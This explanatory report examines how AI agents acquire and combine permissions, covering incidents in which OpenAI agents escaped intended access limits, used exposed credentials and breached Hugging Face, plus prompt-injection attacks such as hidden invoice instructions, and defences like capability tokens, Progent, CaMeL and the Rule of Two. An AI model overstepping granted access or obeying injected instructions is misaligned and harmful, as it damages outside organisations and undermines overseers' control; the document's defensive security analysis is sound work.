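OpenAI's case is the hardest for a checkpoint because its agents gained access that OpenAI had tried to block. A model that can find unknown flaws can acquire permissions that nobody gave it. Supporters of the checkpoint can reply that OpenAI had granted more access than it realised. The package service could reach the internet, so an agent that could use the service needed only one flaw to reach the internet too. A reviewer who asked what the service could reach would have seen that route in May,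 although not the flaw that opened it. OpenAI's new ban on indirect access follows the same reasoning. But closing the known routes doesn't show that the remaining ones are safe. With a model this good at breaking software, a gatekeeper also has to decide whether to run the test at all.

Some of the accidental grants came from outside the AI companies. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the public internet, and CERT-In reported that agents in India had used exposed credentials and connection settings. A leaked password that lets its holder change data is a standing permission for anyone who finds it. A gatekeeper at an AI company can't refuse such a permission because he doesn't know it exists. He can only limit where the agent can connect. The rest is up to the resource owner, the party whose system the password opens.

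### The limits of incident reports

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose agents misbehaved. Unusually, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic had managed to contact two of its three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. When the affected organisation notices nothing, the public learns of an incident only if the developer looks for it, recognises it and reports it. A company that searches its records thoroughly will therefore look worse than one that doesn't. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

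METR's investigation at OpenAI was independent, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The scope left out the training incidents in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster and the effectiveness of its safeguards. METR could therefore check how the agents behaved, but the account of who might have stopped them, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. Three investigators spent six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, nothing important to the conclusions was taken out. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive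 claims.

Claims about what would have prevented an incident need similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. By its own account, OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, using hindsight about the kinds of behaviour involved, so they may do worse on future incidents.

The reports don't provide a reliable rate. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. Most of Anthropic's tests normally have no internet connection, whereas all of AISI's runs had one. The rate also differed between models in AISI's tests, with Mythos 5 going out of scope in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI's runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that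 an earlier agent had left behind.

None of these reports shows how often agents with open access finish a test without trouble, or how often a reviewer prevented an incident by refusing access. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. To show whether checkpoints work, the logs would also have to include every grant and refusal of access, and the tests in which nothing went wrong.

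## Least privilege and capability-based security

OpenAI's agents needed the package service only to install software, but the service could also reach the internet. Since people first shared computers, engineers have worried about programs with more power than their job requires. They developed principles in response, which a gatekeeper can use as specific criteria to check a system against.

The small firm with the hosting bill might now want an agent to handle all its routine invoices. The quickest way is to let the agent log in as the bookkeeper, but then it can read and delete her email, write to anyone in her name, open the payroll and pay anybody up to 10,000 dollars. The job needs only four permissions: read incoming invoices, read the contracts and the list of approved suppliers, pay a supplier on that list up to 300 dollars at a time, and write to the bookkeeper when something looks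 wrong.

### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out design principles that security engineers still use. Three of them apply directly to the invoice agent.

- Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires.
- Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless somebody has specifically granted it.
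- Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including the hundredth access by a program that passed the first 99 checks.

Fail-safe defaults matter most when someone makes a mistake, as in Anthropic's tests at Irregular. If the firm lists only what the agent may not do and forgets to include payroll, the agent can read everyone's salary and nobody notices. Complete mediation matters when circumstances change. If the firm drops a supplier on the 10th but checks the agent's permissions only at the start of the month, a payment to that supplier on the 15th still goes through.

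Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended separation of privilege, which requires two keys for a sensitive operation. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* illustrate it with a missile that two parties must agree to launch. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial describes something close to a permission checkpoint, a "prescript," which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule gives a person the opportunity to judge whether the access is needed.

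### Lists and tokens

A computer system has to record these decisions somewhere. Here they are for the bookkeeper, the invoice agent and another agent that writes monthly reports.

| | Incoming invoices | Contracts and supplier list | Bank account | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | read, edit, delete | read, edit, delete | pay anyone, up to 10,000 dollars | read all, write to anyone |
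| Invoice agent | read | read | pay listed suppliers, up to 300 dollars each time | write to the bookkeeper |
| Reporting agent | none | read | view the balance | none |

Each column can become an access-control list. The bank keeps a list of who may use the account and for what, and when a request arrives, it identifies the sender and checks the list. Each row can become a set of capability tokens, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced as "capabilities" in a 1966 paper on computers that run several programs at once. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names. The bank then checks the ticket and doesn't need to look up the holder.

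Access lists make it easy to see who can pay from the account, but someone has to search every list in the firm to find out everything the invoice agent can do. Tokens keep an agent's permissions in one place, so they are easier to review. But a thief can use a stolen token unless the system also ties it to a particular holder.

Tokens are also easy to cut down. One design, the macaroon, which Google researchers published in 2014, uses a keyed hash function H, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and practically impossible to reverse. It could work like this for the hosting bill:

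1. The bank has a secret key *k*. It gives the bookkeeper's software a token with an identifier, *id*, and a signature, *s*₀ = H(*k*, *id*).
2. The software adds the condition *c*₁, "listed suppliers only, up to 300 dollars", and calculates *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, *c*₁). It gives the agent *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁ but keeps *s*₀.
3. The agent wants a second agent to make the hosting payment. It adds *c*₂, "Northway Hosting only, before 31 October", calculates *s*₂ = H(*s*₁, *c*₂) and passes on the narrower token without *s*₁.
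4. The bank, which knows *k*, recalculates the chain from the identifier and the conditions. It pays only if the result matches *s*₂ and the payment meets every condition.

The second agent can add more conditions, but it can't remove *c*₂, because that would require *s*₁. The token expires automatically at the end of October. To revoke it sooner, the bank puts *id* on a list of cancelled identifiers, which disables the original token and every token made from it.

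Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that uses macaroons to limit delegation between agents. They point out that the cryptography stops an agent from widening a token's scope, but that a language model may have chosen that scope.

Tokens also don't record how many times an action has been carried out. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants one item, and an agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A timeout can also cause the hosting bill to be paid twice, if the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. The usual remedy is to reserve the money before paying and label every attempt with the same identifier so that the bank recognises a repeat. This can fail if the agent changes its plan after the timeout, for instance by splitting the bill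 into two card payments with new identifiers. Revoking the token then blocks another attempt, but somebody still has to ask the bank whether the first one succeeded.

Even simple revocation can be missing. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* in May and June 2026, they found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened.

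### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy made the classic case for tokens in a 1988 paper called *The Confused Deputy*. A company that sold time on shared computers had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

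The compiler had no reason to write to the billing file, which the user had no right to touch. It wrote statistics under its own permission and output at the user's request, and the operating system couldn't tell which of the two a given write was for. With capability tokens, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of just its name. He had no token for the billing file, so the compiler would not have received one.

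An agent logged in as the bookkeeper is in the compiler's position because it reads text from strangers while holding her credentials. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line in white type on a white background, telling the reader to forward the last 50 invoices to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the mail server accepts the bookkeeper's login and sends the message. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists the confused deputy among the threats to agents that run on a user's own machine. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the same pattern among attackers' goals: getting the agent to do what the attacker has no permission to do directly.

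Agents are harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user, and could have made the program use the user's token for that file and its own token for the statistics file. A language model receives the bookkeeper's request and the invoice as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence from either as an instruction. So an agent that holds the four narrow tokens can still be tricked into using them. But the narrow tokens limit the damage, because the hidden line can no longer make the agent open the mailbox or the payroll. At worst, it causes a misleading message to the bookkeeper or a wrong payment to a supplier the firm already knows, and a cap on the monthly total would prevent a long series of such payments.

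### Checks outside the model

Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output other software must validate before anything runs. Agentao works this way, with the model proposing an action and the host application authorising it, though Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety.

Such a check typically allows an action, denies it, or requires a person to approve it. For the invoice agent, the firm might allow any reading of invoices, require the bookkeeper's approval for payments to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past month, and deny everything it hasn't listed. Requiring approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email to an outsider.

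Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system of this kind that Microsoft engineers built for more than 20 agents working on a cloud network. Every call has to pass a series of checks, any of which can refuse it. They cover the platform, the tool, the particular function, the values the agent supplies, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open. The agent also has an identity of its own, which the system combines with that of the person it works for:

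effective permissions = the person's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions ∩ what the situation allows

Suppose a bookkeeper can pay up to 10,000 dollars and her agent's role is capped at 300. The agent can then pay up to 300 on her behalf, and if she loses her access to the bank, so does the agent. The log also shows whether she made a payment or the agent made it for her, which a shared login would hide. METR found that agents inside AI companies usually had much the same permissions as whoever launched them, with no separate limit like the 300-dollar cap. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents.

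Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes and 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions, all of which the system blocked. It wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. These are the company's own figures, and the 47 can't include attempts that nobody detected. The lack of unauthorised changes also owes a lot to a rule that agents can't alter core systems or network devices. Agents must instead send changes through a "playbook", a fixed procedure that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. For the small firm, this would mean replacing the agent's payment permission with a fixed routine that checks the supplier and the amount before it pays.

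Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the model had hallucinated access to them. Fail-safe defaults are therefore useful even when there is no attacker.

A system can record a policy correctly and still fail to pass its limits on to the service that carries out the action. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this limit but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The credential is valid, so the mail service would accept it and deliver to anyone. The invoice agent's permission to write only to the bookkeeper could fail in the same way. Either the mail service has to receive the restriction, or other software has to enforce it before the request gets there. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey never give the agent the credentials. In one,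 called SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the password and carries out only that operation.

### Progent: rules that can tighten by themselves

Someone has to write the rules for each task, and a firm with hundreds of kinds of task won't do it by hand. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them from the user's request, while ordinary software enforces them. Simplified, the rules for the invoice agent would be:

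```
allow read_file     when folder == "invoices"
allow read_file     when folder == "contracts"
allow send_payment  when payee in supplier_list and amount <= 300
allow send_message  when to == "bookkeeper"
```

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. The agent gets an explanation and can try something else.

An agent learns things as it works, so the language model may propose new rules after each step. This is risky because the model may have just read an attacker's instructions. Progent therefore compares the proposed policy with the old one. The change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, determines which it is. If a proposal raises the payment limit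 from $300 to $10,000, for example, the solver can find a $301 payment that only the new policy allows. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval, which the user can set to be given by a person, by fixed rules for each tool, or automatically.

Progent is in effect a small permission checkpoint. It suggests that a checkpoint could handle a large number of permission updates by requiring approval only for those that widen permissions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers have planted instructions in the data, 6 per cent of the updates needed approval. That share would probably be higher if Shi and colleagues hadn't allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

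Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks. They also simulated a careless user by having the software accept every expansion, so the results don't test the solver's guarantee, which only helps if the user rejects some expansions. The results show that GPT-4o, which served as both the agent and the rule-writer, wrote fairly good rules. Its initial rules alone, without any updates, reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent.

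*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a language model to filter malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The solver addresses this if a careful person reviews each expansion of permissions, because it flags any new permission regardless of why the model proposed it. With automatic approval, the criticism still holds. The paper also criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, a limitation Shi and colleagues accept. An invoice could still cause the agent to misinform the bookkeeper about what she owes.

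### CaMeL: keeping strangers' text out of the plan

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) goes further and tracks where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, gives a clear account of how it works. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two language models. One plans and never sees untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but can't call tools. From the bookkeeper's request, the planning model might write:

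```
bill     = read_file("invoices/northway-october")
contract = read_file("contracts/northway")
amount   = extract(bill, "amount due")
fee      = extract(contract, "monthly fee")
if amount == fee:
    send_payment(supplier_list["Northway Hosting"], amount)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs this plan line by line, and the reading model handles the extraction. A hidden line in the invoice can't add an instruction to forward other invoices, because the plan was complete before the invoice was opened.

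The attacker could still falsify data that the plan uses. If the plan had taken the account number from the invoice, a forged invoice could have redirected the money without changing any of the plan's steps. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tool, the arguments and their labels against a policy that allows or denies the call. The firm's policy could require that account numbers come from the supplier list, and CaMeL would then block the payment because of the forged number's label, even if the number looked normal.

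Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its protections on, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Part of the loss comes from CaMeL's design, since some tasks depend on instructions in the data. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. CaMeL's planner never reads the list, so it can't plan the steps, whereas Progent can widen its rules once the agent has read it.

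*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps in CaMeL's design: it trusts the initial request completely, it doesn't protect the text that the agent gives the user, and it can leak information through side channels such as timing. Garby, Gordon and Sands found another, discussed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The interpreter can miss a dependency when an untrusted condition determines whether a line runs. Suppose a plan sets `late = "no"`, then changes it to "yes" if the invoice mentions a late fee. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the second assignment never runs and "no" keeps its trusted label, even though the value of `late` depended on the invoice.

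*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and inherits this flaw. It also openly permits what it calls branch steering, in which untrusted data chooses among the branches of an approved plan. In the plan above, anyone who can alter the invoice can stop the hosting payment by changing the amount. This could take the website down, but that is much less serious than letting an attacker choose where the money goes.

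### When nobody knows what the task will need

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what the job requires. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that both of the ways phones grant permissions suit agents badly. Granting permissions at installation requires the developer to know in advance what the app will use, but an agent decides as it goes. Asking at the moment of use works for an app that needs the camera once, but an agent may need dozens of data items for a single request, and people who face too many prompts stop reading them.

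Wu and colleagues propose predicting users' answers. They asked 205 people which data they would share with an assistant in various situations, and trained a system on the responses. It matched people's decisions 85.1 per cent of the time, or 94.4 per cent when counting only its most confident predictions. One error in seven might be tolerable when deciding whether to share a home city with a travel site, but not for payments, which the study didn't cover.

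Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first gets limited access to look around, then searches for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and asks for more only if there is none. They argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Suppose an invoice arrives as a scanned image. The agent could send it to an online text-recognition service or run a slower program on the firm's own computer. If it has already chosen the online service, then permission to send invoices to an outside company is the minimum it needs, and a reviewer who sees only that plan will probably approve it. The reviewer should therefore ask what other plans would do the job. Often no plan is clearly best, because one may need more private data while another shares less data with more people.

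Least privilege still takes work to apply, and existing systems don't yet make it easy. None of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on a language model. They think a system could combine all three, because several already manage two.

### A shell in place of four permissions

Fine distinctions between tools lose their value if one of the tools can do anything. Suppose the firm gives the invoice agent a shell so that it can convert awkward file formats. The agent may now run commands, and a command can read the payroll and send it outside the firm. Progent can test the text of a command against a pattern, but an agent can write the same operation in many ways, or save a program to a file and run it under a harmless-looking name. Shi and colleagues chose to control tool calls because all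 of an agent's outside effects pass through them, but with a shell, one permitted call can have thousands of effects.

The firm can instead enforce the limit beneath the shell, by running the shell in a container that holds a read-only copy of the invoices and has no network connection or bank credentials. The agent can then run any command, and the worst it can do is waste time and spoil its own copies. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey checks which file or object a command reaches instead of relying on its name. However, controls at this level can be coarser than a check on the call. A network filter can detect a connection to the bank but may be unable to check whether the payment matches the contract.

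This is no great loss for the invoice agent, which could use a file-conversion tool instead of a general shell. A software engineer's agent needs a real shell, and often a network connection and the company's code, so it still has a lot of power when confined. The case for fine-grained permissions is strongest for routine office work and weakest for the coding agents that AI companies use most.

### Rules and intent

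Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can't express every restriction that depends on meaning. For example, a rule can compare an amount with 300 but can't check whether the firm owes the money.

As a partial substitute, Zhou and Zhang propose defining what each source of information may decide. For example, the supplier list may determine which bank account belongs to Northway Hosting. An invoice may supply the amount due, but it may not change the list, even if it announces a new bank account. They add that limiting a source to short answers isn't enough. Even if the agent may take only a yes or no from a document on whether a draft is approved for release, a yes can still lead it to send confidential data out of the firm. The system must therefore check whether the document's author was entitled to approve the release.

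Rules like these would stop the forged account number, the hidden instruction and the unauthorised approval. But they would not stop the firm from paying a genuine supplier's 240-dollar invoice for a service it cancelled last week, if nobody has updated the contract folder. The payee is on the list, the amount matches and every value comes from the right source. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The firm can cap the loss from such an invoice, and the bookkeeper can check a few payments each month against the services the firm still uses.

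## How modest permissions add up to large powers

The small firm chose the invoice agent's four permissions together, for one job, but most agents get theirs one at a time. Suppose the bookkeeper has another agent that helps with correspondence, and over a few months she asks for it to be allowed to read web pages, send messages and read her mailbox. Each request looks harmless. With only the first or only the second permission, the agent would have no access to secrets, and with only the third, it couldn't pass on what it read.

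An agent that can read web pages, search a mailbox and send messages might open a supplier's web page where an attacker has hidden a request to find the firm's bank correspondence and send it to an outside address. If the model follows the request, the agent has permission for every step.

### Two rules about combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick any agent that has all three, because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's.

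One or two tools may be enough to give an agent all three parts. A mailbox supplies two, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Willison describes a GitHub connector that has all three in a single tool. Even a tool that only requests web pages can pass information to whoever runs them, so the bookkeeper's agent may not have needed permission to send messages.

Researchers had found this weakness in more than a dozen products by mid-2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. But no vendor can do that for a user who combines tools from several sources. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

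Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The invoice agent has all three because it reads outsiders' invoices, sees the firm's contracts and makes payments. The firm has already weakened C by limiting whom the agent can pay and write to, one of the options Meta gives for an email assistant. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens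 internal systems.

Property C is broader than Willison's third part because it includes changing state. But Meta's rule accepts A and C together. Posting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. For instance, a malicious page might get it to deface the firm's website. He added that an exception for A and C would spoil the rule's simplicity.

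Another weakness is that the rule covers only one session. If an agent saves notes from the web today and reads them tomorrow with access to the mailbox, any attacker's text in those notes enters the new session. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that supervision fails when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Counting the combinations

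A cautious firm might try to review every combination of tools. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At ten minutes each, reviewing the triples alone would take 190 hours, and a 21st tool would add 190 more triples. Counting every set of two or more, 20 tools have more than a million combinations.

Even a complete review of sets would miss the order in which an agent uses its tools. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give an example. An agent repairing a failed website may select unreviewed code, record a review and direct customers to the selected code. It may not send customers to code that nobody has reviewed. Compare two sequences:

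1. Select the code, record the review, direct customers to it.
2. Select the code, direct customers to it.

A safe sequence of actions and a forbidden one can end with the same permitted action. A checker that looks only at the current action must treat both the same way, so it either blocks the safe sequence or allows the forbidden one. To get both right, it needs a memory of what the agent has already done.

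### A limit on what any checker can decide

The firm might use a program to check, from everyone's permissions and the rules for passing them on, whether a particular permission could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can do this correctly for every possible system.

Their model is a table of rights like the one for the bookkeeper and her agents, in which the rows are called subjects and the columns objects. Commands change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A simple command might be:

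```
command share(giver, receiver, file)
    if own in (giver, file)
    then enter read into (receiver, file)
```

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can lead to a leak, and safe otherwise. Leaks in this sense aren't always bad, because any useful system lets people share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe.

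The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next square, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces old rights with new ones, and when the machine needs more tape, the command also creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, none can decide safety for every system of permissions.

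Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected errors in two of the paper's other arguments. The main theorem still holds, including under what they consider a more natural definition of safety, in which a system is safe if a right can never appear in a cell that lacked it at the start.

The question can be answered for some restricted systems, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The last row of the table comes from work by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes that work.

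| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command tests at most one right | Yes |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and commands test up to two rights | No |
| Subjects pass on rights only through fixed "take" and "grant" rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

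The theorem still allows proofs that particular arrangements of agents are safe, as Harrison and colleagues point out. A firm with three agents and a fixed table can check its own arrangement. Checking gets harder when agents can start other agents and pass permissions to them, because this adds rows to the table while the system runs. Real computers have limited memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but answering it may still take too long to be useful. A gatekeeper therefore has good reason to insist on simple rules for passing on permissions, even if they rule out some convenient arrangements.

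The theorem also doesn't cover what happened to the bookkeeper, because no permissions changed when her agent leaked the bank correspondence. The agent could read the mailbox throughout, and the attacker never had permission to, but the attacker got the contents anyway. The firm's table could be safe in the 1976 sense and still allow this leak.

### Many small payments

A small permission can become a large one when an agent uses it repeatedly. The invoice agent may pay up to 300 dollars at a time, but 40 payments of 300 dollars in an afternoon come to 12,000 dollars, and each one passes the check.

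The usual remedy is a limit on the total, say 3,000 dollars a month. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. Suppose the firm has spent 2,800 dollars this month and two agents each ask to pay 200 dollars at the same moment. If the system checks both requests before it records either, it approves both and the total reaches 3,200 dollars.

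A budget that resets every session doesn't limit an agent's total spending, because ten sessions give it ten budgets. Spending can at least be added up across sessions, but a limit of ten messages a day does little to prevent a leak, since one message can contain the whole customer list.

### Work passed between agents

Suppose the firm splits the correspondence work among three agents, with one reading web pages, one reading the mailbox and one sending messages. No single agent has all the permissions needed for a leak. But if the agents exchange text, the web reader can pass the hidden instruction to the mail reader, which can then pass the bank correspondence to the sender. The group might therefore break the Rule of Two even if each agent satisfies it.

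*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, describes a similar problem in chains of agents. An agent usually carries out any request that doesn't trigger its safety filters, so as the chain gets longer, a small misunderstanding or a harm that depends on context can pass down it unquestioned. The paper proposes that agents stop and challenge a request, or ask a person, when it is technically safe but ambiguous in context. This would help with honest misunderstandings, but it depends on the model's judgement, which hidden instructions are meant to subvert.

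Accountants deal with the same risk among people through separation of duties, so that nobody controls every step of a sensitive job. The person who adds suppliers to the list doesn't pay them, so a fraud needs two people. The firm could likewise let one agent propose new suppliers and another pay them. This protection is weaker for agents because two copies of one model may well fall for the same trick, which two employees are unlikely to do. Agents may also cooperate when their operators mean them to work separately, as OpenAI's did in July through their improvised message board.

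The firm can also limit what an agent passes on. With macaroons, for example, an agent can hand over only a narrower version of its own permission. This works along a single chain, but a helper might get "read the mailbox" from one agent and "send messages" from another, a combination that neither agent had. The firm has to check the helper's combined permissions as well as what each agent gives it.

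Withdrawing a permission has a similar complication. In VERA, another system Zhou and Zhang describe, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authority remains valid. That makes sense for an agent that serves two departments, but a manager who revokes her own grant may wrongly believe she has ended the agent's access.

### Permissions that grow over months

In March, the firm lets the correspondence agent look up suppliers on the web. In June, a supplier complains about slow replies, so the bookkeeper lets the agent send messages. In September, she goes on holiday and gives it access to her mailbox. Nobody ever requests all three permissions at once, and each time the reviewer asks what the new one adds, the answer is a little convenience.

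Keeping permissions fixed is unattractive because people's requests change. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) gave agents two tasks in a row from the AgentDojo benchmark, with no attacker involved. Agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when they kept the permissions written for the first request, and in 41 when the system wrote new permissions for each request. Replacing the old permissions each time would prevent them from accumulating, but an organisation that only added new ones would end up with an ever longer list.

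There is little direct evidence about how agents' permissions add up over months. *CreepScope* (2026) studies permissions that stay open after an agent has finished with them, using 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps. It leaves out human approval and handoffs between agents. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within what their users authorised. It stops each run after five minutes or 35 turns, and notes that it may miss failures that emerge over days, repeated sessions or long chains of delegation. The concern that agents' permissions gradually widen therefore rests mostly on reasoning, although a similar pattern is familiar in companies, where people who change jobs internally may keep their old access.

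The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to look at everything the agent can already do whenever someone requests a new permission. In September, that would have shown that mailbox access completed the trifecta. Expiry dates also help with permissions people have stopped using, but they do less for those in daily use, which people will keep renewing.

### Experiments in which every step was permitted

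*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people notice these combinations. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only the request can't tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

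The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them violations. Reviewers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55 per cent of the violations. Those who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of events approved 32.5 per cent. Those who saw the same facts rearranged to state the combined consequence in one place approved 24.2 per cent, but the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw the rearranged version still approved 22 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 7 of 40 that were visible in the request itself. The volunteers were unpaid and were not protecting their own data, so the exact rates may differ in an office.

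Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks where data came from. It records what the agent does and treats each file the agent writes as derived from everything that went into it, so renaming the invoice rows doesn't hide them. The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent, with a small loss in legitimate work.

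Tracking where data came from isn't enough, because the totals the auditor may see also come from the raw rows. The monitor also has to track what the agent did to the data, which it can't do for tools it doesn't observe. In the version tested, it blocked actions when it lacked the evidence to decide, which is safer but stops some harmless work. *AgentCap* (2026) similarly combines labels for the origin of data with rules that forbid certain combinations. The researchers wrote the rules for each AgentDojo domain from the descriptions of its tools and tasks. A firm would have to write rules for its own tools and revise them when the tools changed.

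Zhu and Wang tested their own method on 96 cases, half of which drifted from the approved task into a forbidden outcome. Their checker, which compares every new subgoal with the approved task, prevented all 48 forbidden outcomes and let the 48 harmless cases finish. A simpler checker that followed only the sequence of actions let 11 forbidden outcomes through because the violations involved something it didn't track, such as out-of-date information. The cases were small and fully specified, and a trusted person had already approved a precise description of each task. The results show that a checker with the right records can enforce such a description, but writing one for ordinary office work may be much harder.

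### Are most combinations harmless?

A sceptic can point out that most combinations of tools are harmless. A calculator, a calendar and a weather service pose no threat together, so reviewing that combination wastes time.

The available figures partly support this. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools published for the Model Context Protocol for abilities that an attacker could chain together to steal private data. It concludes that 8.7 per cent of the tools have such an ability, and that most of these cover only one of the three stages an attack needs. At that rate, a set of 20 tools would contain fewer than two on average. But it also counts 5,666 tools, or 46 per cent, as potentially risky, which would be about nine in 20. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as risky.

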